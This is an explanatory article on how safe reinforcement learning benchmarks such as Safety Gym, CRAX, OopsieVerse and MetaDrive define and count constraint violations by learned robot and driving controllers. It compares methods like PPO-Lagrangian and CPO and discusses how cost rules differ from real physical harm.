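# Benchmarking constraint violations by learned driving and robot controllers, in simulation and on physical platforms

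## What is tested, and what counts as a violation

Engineers now train much of the software that drives cars and controls robots instead of writing its rules by hand. A benchmark for constraint violations measures how often this software breaks a stated safety rule during a task, for example by touching an obstacle, leaving the road or exceeding a speed limit. Most of these benchmarks run in simulation, where a crash does no damage. Fewer studies repeat the test on physical machines.

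In one of the simpler tests, a small wheeled robot must drive to a marked goal in a simulated arena. Each time it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. Circles on the floor mark hazards. The robot can drive straight through them, and the quickest route often does. At every time step the simulator outputs a reward and a cost. The reward is positive when the robot gets closer to the goal, with a bonus on arrival. The cost is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. The run ends after 1,000 steps, and the simulator shuffles the layout. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced this test as part of Safety Gym, a suite of such tasks from the AI company OpenAI.

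The controller is the trained program that turns the robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Most research papers call it the policy. An episode is one run from reset to end. The test is closed-loop, meaning the controller's commands change where the robot goes and therefore what its sensors read next. A bad turn at step 100 can therefore cause trouble at step 200. Scoring a controller against recorded driving is not closed-loop, because the recording stays the same whatever the controller would have done.

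Together these pieces form a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error: it consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost and a cost limit *d*:

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

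Here π is the controller, and $J_R$ and $J_C$ are its expected total reward and expected total cost per episode, meaning the averages over a very large number of episodes. Ray and his co-authors set *d* to 25, so a robot met the constraint if it spent, on average, no more than 25 of its 1,000 steps inside hazards.

Theoretical work often discounts future costs. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) multiplies a cost *t* steps into the episode by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a step in a hazard halfway through a 1,000-step episode counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster successor to Safety Gym, defines its constraint with discounting but scores the finished controllers without it. The proof and the results table can therefore concern different quantities, even within one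 paper.

The formula does not specify which events should incur a cost. In the easier of Safety Gym's two constrained versions of the wheeled-robot task, the arena contains a vase that the robot can hit without incurring one. Violations can also involve posture rather than collisions. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk under the rule that its base must stay at least 0.67 m above the ground, with limits on how far it may lean. When they trained the same robot to crawl, the final rule required its base and head to stay below 0.2 m, which a robot obeying the walking rule would violate continuously.

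The cost limit is also a convention. Safety Gym supplies the costs but leaves the threshold to whoever runs the test. Tomilin and colleagues kept the limit of 25 for eight tasks, including a robot arm reaching for a target and a humanoid moving under a low ceiling, and 25 units of cost can hardly mean the same thing in each. Even within the hazard test, a robot that sits in one hazard for 20 steps gets the same total as one that clips 20 hazards for one step each.

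### Four kinds of constraint

A limit on average total cost is one of several ways to write a safety rule. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven formulations. For reading test results, these reduce to four kinds. In the table, $c_t$ is the cost at step *t*.

| What the rule limits | Condition | Example in the hazard test |
|---|---|---|
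| Expected total cost | $E[c_1 + \dots + c_T] \le d$ | On average, at most 25 hazard steps per episode |
| Probability of a violation | $P(c_t > 0 \text{ for some } t) \le p$ | At most 5 episodes in 100 contain any hazard step |
| Cost at every step | $E[c_t] \le d_t \text{ for every } t$ | At step 300, as at any other, at most 1 robot in 100 is inside a hazard |
| Any violation at all | $P(c_t = 0 \text{ for every } t) = 1$ | The robot never enters a hazard |

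A common variant of the probability rule limits the chance that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. For the driver, consumption on the current trip matters more than the average over many trips. The matching test statistic is the violation rate, the share of episodes whose total cost exceeds the threshold. Some studies use the same name for the share of episodes with any violation, which can be very different. Per-step rules suit limits that change during an episode, such as the speed limit on a road.

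A controller can meet a limit on average and still fail the other criteria. Suppose two controllers each run 100 episodes under an average limit of 25 steps in hazards per episode. Controller A spends 20 steps in hazards in every episode. Controller B avoids hazards in 98 episodes, but in the other two it drives into one at once and stays there for all 1,000 steps. Both average 20 steps, so both meet the limit. A fails the 5% probability rule because it enters a hazard in every episode, while B passes because it does so in only 2% of them. However, A has the lower violation rate, at 0% compared with 2% for B. If A's 20 steps always come at the same point in the episode, say because a hazard lies just in front of the starting point, A also breaks any sensible per-step limit. Neither controller comes close to avoiding violations entirely.

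The average cost limits how often high-cost episodes can occur. Because cost is never negative, a controller with a mean of 25 can reach a total of 100 or more in at most a quarter of its episodes (Markov's inequality), which is a weak safety guarantee. A more useful bound is that the probability of an episode containing any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A limit of 25 makes this bound uninformative, since a probability never exceeds 1, but a limit of 0.05 guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain a violation.

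Mestres and colleagues rely on this second inequality. They wanted a probability rule, but training on it directly tended to stall, possibly because the signal is sparse, so they trained on a very tight cumulative cost limit instead. They note that the two rules are not equivalent, because the tight cost limit is sufficient for the probability rule but stricter than necessary. For example, controller B satisfies a 5% probability rule while averaging 20 unsafe steps. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) shows that being safe for the required fraction of the time is necessary, but not sufficient, for staying safe throughout with that probability. A robot that spends 97.5% of its steps outside hazards can still enter one in every episode.

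Tomilin and colleagues describe a limit on expected total cost as the most widely adopted formulation in the field, and they test it themselves. One reason for its popularity is that cost then has the same mathematical form as reward, so the same algorithms can handle both. Another may be that stricter rules reduce performance: Wachi and colleagues note that rules which must hold with certainty usually bring higher safety but lower reward. So when a paper reports that a controller "satisfies the constraint", it usually means that the average cost stayed within the limit, and readers need a separate figure to know how often the robot hits something.

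### Violations during training and after it

A test can count the violations a controller commits during training, those it commits once trained, or both. Violations can occur during training because the controller starts with no information about hazards. It tries actions more or less at random, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing the suite, gives the example of a factory arm that flails about at the start of training and could hit someone working nearby.

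Ray and colleagues count violations both during training and by the finished controller. They use the average total cost per episode for the finished controller and the cost rate for training, which is the total cost incurred divided by the total number of steps. A run that stayed at the limit throughout would have a cost rate of 25/1,000, or 0.025. The wheeled robot trained for ten million steps, so even that run would include 250,000 steps inside hazards. As the measure's designers acknowledge, a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one.

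Which violations matter for safety depends on where the controller is trained. If it learns in a simulator and only the finished version runs on a machine, its final violations are the ones that matter, and the quarter of a million simulated ones hurt nobody. If it learns on the hardware itself, or keeps learning after deployment, violations during training matter too, because each is a physical event that may damage the robot or injure a bystander. In 2019 Ray and his co-authors expected that the difficulty of simulating complex settings would push training into the real world, but at least some recent work has gone the other way. Mestres and colleagues trained controllers for a humanoid and a small drone entirely in simulation, then ran them on the physical robots with no further training.

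The training record is still worth checking in such cases. If cost rises and falls from one update to the next, a controller saved at a low point may pass and one saved slightly later may fail, so the verdict depends on when training stopped. Safety during training must still be measured even when a method has a theoretical guarantee of it. Mestres and colleagues prove such a guarantee for their method, but report that their experiments did not meet some of its conditions, including the required number of sample episodes per update.

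### The methods under comparison

Most of the controllers in these benchmarks are trained with variants of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves a controller in small steps. Plain PPO does not account for constraint violations and serves as the unconstrained reference.

The simplest remedy is a fixed penalty, which subtracts a constant *w* times the cost from the reward before training as usual. Suppose a shortcut crosses a hazard for five steps and saves time worth 8 units of reward. At *w* = 1 the penalty is 5, so taking the shortcut still increases the total reward. At *w* = 2 the penalty is 10, so it doesn't. Nobody can work out beforehand which *w* will produce an average cost of 25. Too small a penalty gives an unsafe controller, and too large a penalty may give one that learns nothing. When Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid to squat, a well-chosen penalty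 did about as well as their more elaborate method, but the right weight depended heavily on the task. On the drone, raising the penalties made training unstable. In Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark, a controller trained on reward minus cost stayed within the limit on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level and two of the eight at the hardest.

PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty as it goes. The weight becomes a Lagrange multiplier λ, and after each round of training the algorithm changes it in proportion to the gap between observed cost and limit:

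$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(\text{observed cost} - d)\bigr)$$

The designer sets a limit on the cost, and the algorithm adjusts the multiplier to bring the observed cost to that limit. If the limit is 25, the observed cost is 40 and the step size α is 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.15. A multiplier of 1.00 therefore becomes 1.15, and each hazard step in the next round reduces the reward by 1.15. If the cost then drops to 18, the multiplier falls by 0.07 to 1.08.

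That search tends to overshoot. The multiplier rises as long as cost is above the limit of 25, even when cost is falling fast, so it peaks just as cost reaches the limit and then pushes cost well below it. The same then happens in reverse. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the pattern from control engineering, where a controller that reacts only to accumulated error oscillates in the same way. They added terms for the current size of the error and its rate of change, which damped the swings and cut violations during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats both earlier update rules as special cases of a more general one, which has so far been tested only in simulation.

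Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam, Held and their co-authors, has no price that drifts from round to round. At each update it looks for the controller with the best predicted reward among those that satisfy two conditions: the predicted cost is within the limit, and the new controller behaves much like the old one. The second condition defines a "trust region" of size δ, inside which predictions based on the old controller's experience should still hold. The method comes with a bound on the worst case after an update:

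$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The quantity ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from taking the new controller's action instead of the old one's. The bound is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε, so an ε of only 0.1 allows an excess of 140, which is more than the discounted cost of 100 that a robot would collect by sitting in a hazard forever. Practical versions of CPO also approximate the update, and Ray and his co-authors found that CPO exceeded the limit on virtually all of Safety Gym's tasks, while the Lagrangian methods more or less kept to it. This contradicted the 2017 results, and they inferred that the earlier test tasks had been easier.

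A safety filter leaves the training objective alone and checks each command before it reaches the motors. If a command would lead somewhere unsafe, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe one. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula that is positive in safe states and zero at their edge, and allow only commands that keep its value from falling below zero. If a robot were heading towards a hazard at full speed, the filter would start to brake or turn it some distance away. Filters can support the strictest kind of rule, which allows no violations, but only as far as they predict the robot's motion correctly. Mestres and colleagues point out that filters also do not solve the problem of finding a good controller under a constraint. The underlying controller may keep issuing unsafe commands. A test of a filtered system therefore measures the controller and filter together,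 and its result is hard to interpret without a count of how often the filter changed a command.

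## Robot benchmarks: Safety Gym and its successors

The wheeled robot crossing a floor with hazards is one of 27 tests in Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues made by combining three robots, three tasks and three levels of difficulty. The robots are Point, a simple body that can turn and move forwards or backwards; Car, which steers by driving its two wheels separately; and Doggo, which has four legs with three controls in each. The tasks are Goal, the one described earlier; Button, in which the robot presses the highlighted one of several buttons; and Push, in which it moves a box into a marked area.

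Level 0 contains nothing dangerous, so researchers can use it to check that the robot learns the task. Levels 1 and 2 add elements that incur a cost, with many more at level 2. These include hazards on the floor, vases (light blocks that stand for fragile objects), fixed pillars, and moving "gremlins". In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also incurs a cost. The elements call for different skills, because a robot can drive through a hazard but not a pillar, and a gremlin can hit a robot that is standing still.

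The benchmark assigns all of these events the same cost. At each step, the simulator outputs a separate figure for each kind of unsafe event, but the benchmark combines them into a single cost, which is 1 if anything unsafe happened and 0 otherwise. A robot that knocks a vase while inside a hazard therefore gets a cost of 1, not 2. Anyone who considers collisions with moving objects worse than knocked vases has to use the separate figures.

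Safety Gym also makes perception easy. The robots sense their surroundings with a simulated version of lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each simulated lidar detects only one kind of object, so the robot never has to tell a vase from the box it should be pushing. A violation in Safety Gym is therefore nearly always a failure of control or planning, whereas a real robot can also hit an object by mistaking it for something else.

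### The 2019 comparison

Ray and his co-authors compared five training methods on the 18 tests that contain dangers. Two of them, PPO and its forerunner TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), ignored cost. The others were Lagrangian versions of both and CPO. Each method had three training seeds per test. To average over tests with different scales, the team divided every result by the one for plain PPO:

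| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The Lagrangian methods removed more than 97% of PPO's excess cost but lost at least two thirds of its reward. CPO kept most of the reward but also more than half of the excess cost. The team's ranking rule places every controller that breaks the limit below every controller that meets it, so CPO ranked below the Lagrangian methods despite earning two to three times as much reward. CPO is designed to satisfy the limit, though someone using a less strict rule might call its result a trade-off.

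The top-scoring methods have a weakness that the averages don't show. On the Doggo tests, PPO-Lagrangian's excess cost was 2% of PPO's, but its reward was zero to three decimal places. Plain PPO learned to walk, so the robot was not the obstacle. A robot that barely moves seldom hits anything, so cost alone cannot distinguish it from a careful one. The team also tuned each method by hand and warned that the figures might not show any of them at its best. Each test used only three seeds, so the table is now mainly of historical interest, although later results also show low cost with little movement.

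### What the successors changed

Safety Gym connected to the MuJoCo physics simulator through mujoco-py, a Python library whose maintainers stopped updating it after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite as *Safety-Gymnasium*, which uses MuJoCo directly. They added two robots, a racing car and a four-legged "ant", and more realistic scenes for controllers that work from camera images. In the new velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for running fast but must keep to a speed limit. In the multi-agent tasks, several controllers each move different limbs of one body. A separate set of tasks with a pair of robotic hands runs on graphics processors. The release included code for 16 training methods.

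Ji and his co-authors also changed the physical parameters of Point and Car, because the original versions oscillated too much. Scores on the new Goal task are therefore not strictly comparable with 2019 scores on the old one, even though the robot and rules look the same. Tomilin and colleagues describe Safety-Gymnasium as the most widely used benchmark of its type, and results labelled "Safety Gym" in recent papers usually come from it.

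Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) also tests navigation, but uses the Bullet physics engine. Safe-control-gym (2022) is closer to traditional control engineering. It uses simple systems with known equations of motion, so it can compare methods that rely on a model of the robot with methods that learn by trial and error. Ji and colleagues note that it can also disturb the robot's inputs, state or inertia. These disturbances test whether a controller still respects the constraint when, for example, the machine is heavier than the one it trained on, which Safety Gym cannot test by shuffling obstacles.

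In *OOPSIEVERSE*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) group another suite, GUARD, with safe-control-gym as collections of standard constrained-control problems. They object that all of these benchmarks, including Safety Gym, express safety through an abstract cost or a task-specific rule, and that none models physical damage.

### CRAX

The successors described so far mostly simulate on ordinary processors, which limits how many training runs a research group can do. CRAX runs both the physics and the training on a graphics processor. Tomilin and his co-authors timed it against Safety-Gymnasium on the same hardware, using three tasks that both suites contain. Safety-Gymnasium levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 simulated steps per second, while CRAX reached about 340,000 on one task and about a million on the other two. That makes CRAX 25 to 180 times as fast, a little below the "up to 200x"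 in the paper's abstract. The advantage depends on running thousands of copies of the task at once. With only a few copies, Safety-Gymnasium is faster. The team's full evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor, and they estimate that the same work on Safety-Gymnasium would have taken close to a year.

The evaluation uses eight tasks. In each, one main feature gets harder from level 1 to level 3:

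| Task and robot | What incurs a cost | Change from level 1 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (Point) | Entering or hitting hazards | 12 hazards become 20, 8 of them solid |
| Circle (Point) | Leaving the permitted area or touching hazards | The area shrinks and 2 hazards appear |
| Push (Point) | Touching hazards | The target for the block starts moving |
| Velocity (humanoid) | Exceeding a speed limit | The limit falls from 1.41 to 0.71 m/s |
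| Height (humanoid) | Rising above a height limit | The limit falls from 1.30 to 1.00 m |
| Lift (six-legged spider) | Putting certain feet on the floor | 2 forbidden feet become 4 |
| Pathway (two-legged walker) | Stepping in hazards or falling | The largest gap between hazards falls from 6 to 2 m |
| Reach (two-link arm) | Any part of the arm crossing a hazard | 4 hazards become 10 |

Tomilin and his co-authors trained plain PPO and seven safe-learning methods on all 24 combinations of task and level. They trained each method with ten seeds per combination, and each run lasted 500 million steps. They averaged the reward and cost of the finished controllers over 128 evaluation episodes.

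Three of the seven methods are the fixed penalty, PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version. PPO-Sauté includes the remaining part of the cost limit in the controller's observations, so the controller can take fewer risks as the remainder shrinks. P3O raises its penalty step by step while the cost is too high. FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the controller, as CPO does, but with simpler calculations. CRPO updates the controller to improve reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and to reduce cost when it is not.

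In the results below, a win means the highest reward among methods with an average cost under 25. The other columns give the percentage of tasks on which each method stayed under that limit.

| Method | Wins out of 24 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 25 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| PPO with fixed penalty | 1 | 88 | 38 | 25 | 50 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
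| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 1 | 100 | 50 | 88 | 79 |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 38 | 25 | 12 | 25 |
| P3O | 8 | 62 | 75 | 75 | 71 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 75 | 88 | 88 | 83 |
| CRPO | 3 | 75 | 62 | 38 | 58 |

PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most often, on 23 of the 24 combinations, but won only two. P3O won the most but broke the limit on seven. If meeting the limit matters most, PPO-Lagrangian, the oldest of the specialised methods, is the best choice. The 2019 comparison gave a similar result.

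Some of these verdicts depend on tiny differences in cost, which must be below 25 to pass. On the easiest Goal task, FOCOPS failed with a reward of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, while PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. On the hardest Reach task, CRPO earned more reward than any method that passed, but it failed with a cost of 25.0. PPO-Lagrangian's only failure was at 25.3. Many of these methods use as much of the allowance as they can, so their costs settle very close to the limit and small random differences decide whether they pass. The costs are more informative than the pass rate, which treats FOCOPS's cost of 25.1 on the easiest Goal task and PPO-Sauté's cost of 94 as the same failure.

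As with Doggo, some methods met the cost limit while earning little reward. FOCOPS stayed within the limit on the easiest Velocity task with a reward of 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. On the hardest Lift task, P3O's reward of 0.1 counts as one of the eight wins because every other method that met the limit earned 0.0, though P3O hardly solved the task. Plain PPO earned 15.6 there, at a cost of about 136.

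In three of the 24 combinations, the cost limit hardly tests anything, because plain PPO stays within it while ignoring cost. Two of those three are PPO's wins. PPO's reward is also not a reliable upper bound on the reward available. On the level 2 Goal task, PPO earned 30.0, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 at a quarter of the cost.

Tuning can also change how the algorithms rank. PPO's clip setting restricts how much each update can change the controller. On the easiest Push task, lowering the clip from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, above that of FOCOPS. Their costs stayed within one unit of the limit. FOCOPS doesn't use the clip, so its earlier lead on that task was partly due to the default clip chosen for the other three.

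Tomilin and his co-authors also measured how far each of four leading methods exceeded the limit during training at level 1. P3O, which had the most wins, overshot the most on every task except Circle. On Velocity, its cost exceeded the limit by an average of more than 25 over the whole of training, although the finished controller passed. The PID version of PPO-Lagrangian overshot less than the ordinary version on every task where either exceeded the limit. These figures may matter more than the number of wins for a controller that will learn on hardware.

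All the results so far come from controllers that receive measurements such as joint positions and lidar distances. The team also trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on 64-by-64-pixel camera images. On five of the eight tasks, none of these methods, including plain PPO, learned anything useful, so the difficulty there is not specific to safety. On Goal, Push and Circle, every method earned less reward than it had with measurements, and the cost limit became harder to meet. Images from a camera outside the robot gave worse results than images from one mounted on it. A controller's record with perfect measurements is therefore a poor predictor of its safety when it relies on a camera.

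### Trying for no violations at all

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive cost limit such as 25 is the wrong target when a single violation would be catastrophic. They set the limit to zero and measure the share of episodes without any violation. Existing methods struggle with a limit of zero. CPO ignores reward whenever a controller is over the limit and reduces cost as much as it can, so it spends much of its training doing only that. In Lagrangian methods, a zero limit means the multiplier can rise but never fall, because observed cost is never negative.

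At each update, SB-TRPO calculates the largest cost reduction possible within a small change to the controller. It requires only a fixed fraction of that reduction (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. In theory, this still reaches zero cost eventually if the task has finitely many states and the updates are exact. In practice, neither condition holds, and violations remain. On the level 2 tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, 99% of episodes were free of violations in Circle with the Car robot, but only 68% were in Goal with the Point robot and 66% in Goal with Car.

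Some of the ten rival methods were safer than SB-TRPO on the Goal task. CPO avoided violations in 86% of episodes with Point, but its reward was negative, which is worse than it would have earned by standing still. FOCOPS earned far more than SB-TRPO but avoided violations in only 34% of episodes. SB-TRPO offers a better compromise between reward and safety. None of the methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding other safeguards before deployment.

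Their figures also show that a policy can meet the usual cost limit and still violate constraints in many episodes. SB-TRPO's average cost on the Goal task with Point was 18, well below that limit, yet 32% of its episodes contained a violation. Those episodes averaged about 56 unsafe steps each (18 / 0.32).

A safety filter can perform better if it predicts accurately. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies two kinds of filter to the Car robot in Safety-Gymnasium. Both rely on a backup controller designed only to keep the robot safe. The first filter uses a learned estimate of how safe the current situation is and switches to the backup when the estimate is too low. At every step, the second filter simulates the proposed command followed by the backup controller's commands for a fixed period. If the simulated car comes safely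 to a stop, the filter allows the proposed command. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

With the second filter, the car had no violations during training on either the Goal or the Circle task, over five training seeds. The learned estimate was sometimes wrong, so the first filter allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or an ordinary reinforcement learning method. Neither filter reduced the final reward, and in Circle the second raised it. Oh and colleagues also prove that a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe command and no others, does not reduce long-run reward.

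Several features of the experiment made zero violations easier to achieve. The walls, the four pillars and the goal stayed in the same place, whereas the standard Goal task reshuffles them. More importantly, the filter made its predictions with the simulator, so they matched what would happen in the test. A filter for a physical car would have to use an imperfect model. The count also excludes any violations that occurred while the backup controller was learning by trial and error in simulation. The experiment shows that filtering need not harm learning, but it does not show how many violations would remain with an inaccurate model.

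### Does the cost measure harm?

Ray and his co-authors described their tests as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them. The hazard discs show the difference most clearly. Each step inside a disc adds a cost of 1 at any speed, so a robot that crosses in 20 steps gets a cost of 20, and one going twice as fast gets 10. That might be about right for a patch of spilled acid, where less time means less damage, but it is backwards for a place where people are standing, since a faster robot would hurt them more. The cost for touching a pillar has the same flaw. A robot that hits one at full speed and bounces off may get a cost of 1, while one that leans gently on it for 25 steps uses up the entire allowance.

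Some costs in CRAX increase with the severity of the violation. In the Goal task, the cost of entering a round hazard rises from zero at the edge to its maximum at the centre, and in the Height task the cost grows with the distance above the limit. Neither cost depends on speed or force. The velocity tasks penalise speed, but CRAX sets each limit at 100%, 75% or 50% of the speed that the robot reaches when trained without a limit, rather than basing it on the speed at which a humanoid could injure somebody.

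OopsieVerse, the benchmark by Balaji, Bahety and their co-authors, takes a different approach. It covers household jobs for robot arms, such as shelving a cereal box or pouring water near a laptop, and estimates the damage done along the way. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with a health score of 100. Forces, extreme temperatures and liquids reduce it. For forces, the damage at each step is

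$$\text{damage} = \Lambda \max\bigl(\alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - E,\ 0\bigr)$$

Here $F_{\parallel}$ is the part of the contact force that lies along the object's acceleration, which is large in a knock or a fall. $F_{\perp}$ is the rest, which is large when the robot squeezes something that cannot move away. The weights α and β set how sensitive the object is to each. E is the load it can bear unharmed, and Λ sets how quickly damage builds up beyond that. For example, if an egg has α = β = 1, E = 10 and Λ = 2, a total load of 8 does no damage, while a load of 15 removes 2 × (15 − 10) = 10 points of health at every step. A gentle touch therefore does no damage however long it lasts, whereas Safety Gym penalizes a robot for as long as it leans on a pillar.

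The suite has 32 tasks, split between two existing household simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa. Most of the tasks offer a shortcut that finishes the job but risks damage. Balaji and colleagues tested NVIDIA's GR00T, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot commands, with no extra training for these tasks. It opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but did so without damaging anything in only 4% of attempts. For switching on a stove the figures were 88% and 8%, and for lighting a wood fire 60% and 0%.

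These percentages are rough. The paper reports 30 attempts per task, but every completion rate in its results is a multiple of 4%, which fits 25 attempts and not 30. The share of undamaged completions can also mislead, because it leaves out failed attempts. When GR00T moved an object from the counter to the microwave, it succeeded in 20% of attempts and did no damage in any of those successes. The average health of the scene was still only 29 out of 100, so the failed attempts must have done a lot of damage.

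Damage scores can also improve training. In one experiment, the team trained controllers to imitate human demonstrations. A controller trained on all the countertop-wiping demonstrations always finished the job, but kept every object's health above 95 in only 35% of attempts. Leaving out the demonstrations that had caused damage raised the safe completion rate substantially across five tasks. In another experiment, the team subtracted damage from the reward. The robot's success rate at moving a cup of water safely rose from 20% to 100%, while its rate for safely shelving the cereal box rose only from 13% to 33%. Controllers trained on the less damaging demonstrations also did less harm in a small trial on a physical arm.

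The main weakness is that someone must set each object's thresholds and sensitivities by hand, so two laboratories that disagree about how much force a wine bottle can take would report different safety figures for the same controller. The team acknowledges that the formulas are approximations, and only OmniGibson provides the temperatures and liquids needed for the other two kinds of damage. The score covers damage to objects and the robot, but not injuries to people. It still reflects harm better than a count of steps inside a disc, because a harder blow lowers the score more.

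### Choosing a suite

Which suite to use depends on the claim that the test has to support. Safety-Gymnasium is the natural starting point for comparing a method with published ones, because many papers use it. CRAX suits studies that need many training runs, but its Goal and Push tasks have denser hazards than Safety-Gymnasium's, so the scores are not interchangeable. Safe-control-gym is better for testing whether a controller copes with a change in the robot itself. OopsieVerse suits tests of robot arms that handle breakable things, because it is the only one of these suites whose score depends on how hard the arm presses.

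| Suite | Physics | Cost signal | Robots | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | MuJoCo, through discontinued software | 0 or 1 per step | Point, Car, Doggo | Speed limits, force of contact |
| Safety-Gymnasium | MuJoCo; Isaac Gym for the hand tasks | Costs for hazards and contacts, plus speed limits | Safety Gym's three, a racing car, an ant, shared bodies, robotic hands | Force of contact in the navigation tasks |
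| Safe-control-gym | 3D physics on ordinary processors | Constraints that the user specifies | Simple control systems | Navigation through clutter |
| CRAX | MuJoCo's version for graphics processors | 0 or 1 for some events, graded by depth or height for others | Point, ant, humanoid, spider, two-dimensional walkers and runners, two-link arm | Force of contact, several robots at once, some types of collision |
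| OopsieVerse | OmniGibson or RoboCasa | Loss of health from force, heat or liquid | Household robot arms | Injury to people, measured breaking points |

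## MetaDrive: generated roads and a collision cost

Safety Gym rearranges obstacles on a flat floor. A driving controller must also handle roads it has never seen, and a simulator with a few fixed maps can provide only a limited number of these. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) presented a driving simulator that generates new roads on demand.

### How the simulator builds a test

MetaDrive assembles each map from seven types of road block: straights, curves, ramps, forks, roundabouts, T-intersections and four-way intersections. Every block has sockets, which are short stretches of road where another block can attach. The program randomly picks a block type and its dimensions, such as the number of lanes or the curvature, then rotates the block to line up with a socket on the existing road. If the new block would cross the existing road, the program discards it and tries another.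 After a set number of failures, it removes the previous block too and continues from there. It stops when the map has as many blocks as the tester asked for.

The other cars react to the car under test, following fixed rules for cruising, changing lanes and emergency stops. These rules are based mainly on the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how drivers keep their distance. The other cars can drive around continuously, or wait until the tested car comes near so that they meet it in the middle of an intersection. For safety tests, the simulator also scatters cones, barriers and broken-down vehicles on the road.

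The controller normally receives a list of numbers instead of an image. In the original tests, 240 of these were simulated range readings, each giving the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction, up to 50 m. The rest described the car's steering, heading and speed, its distance from the road edges, and the position of checkpoints about 50 m apart along the route. The controller outputs steering, acceleration and braking commands.

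MetaDrive simulates the chassis and wheels in some detail but gives up photorealistic images for speed. With ten other cars on the road, it runs at about 300 frames per second on an ordinary PC. It offers camera views, but Li and his co-authors found that controllers learned faster from numerical inputs.

### One cost, several versions

The usual cost is 1 at any step in which the car collides with something or is off the road, and 0 otherwise. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for comparing safe-learning methods on driving tasks, uses this rule but doubles the original traffic density. *SafeDreamer* (2023) keeps the rule and adds a camera view to the controller's input. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assigns a cost to collisions and to leaving the lane.

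*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists only collisions as a cost. The wording does not make clear whether a long contact counts once or at every step.

| Test | What costs 1 | Other changes | After a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, generalisation task | Nothing; the test reports the share of episodes with a crash | No scattered obstacles | Episode ends |
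| Li and colleagues, safety task | Each step of collision with a vehicle, obstacle, sidewalk or building | Scattered obstacles | Episode continues |
| Peng and colleagues | Collision with a vehicle, cone or warning triangle | 50 test scenes, separate from the 100 for training | Episode continues |
| Zhang and colleagues | Collision or leaving the road | Twice the traffic | Episode continues |
| *SafeDreamer* | Collision or leaving the road | Camera view added | Episode continues |
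| Hu and colleagues | Collision or leaving the lane | 30 range readings instead of 240 | Episode continues |

None of these versions assigns a cost to speeding, and MetaDrive's original reward includes a bonus that rises with speed. SafeRL-Kit does have a speeding cost of 1 for each step above 1.5 m/s, but it applies to a separate toy task with a small race car.

The counting rule can change which of two controllers looks safer. Suppose one car scrapes along a barrier for 30 consecutive steps, while another hits three different vehicles for one step each:

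| Counting rule | 30-step scrape | Three one-step crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Every step of contact counts | 30 | 3 |
| Each event counts once | 1 | 3 |
| The episode ends at first contact | 1 | 1 |

The scrape is ten times as bad under the first rule, a third as bad under the second and equally bad under the third. When the episode ends at first contact, the cost also excludes everything the car would have done next, so the share of episodes in which the car reaches its destination is essential.

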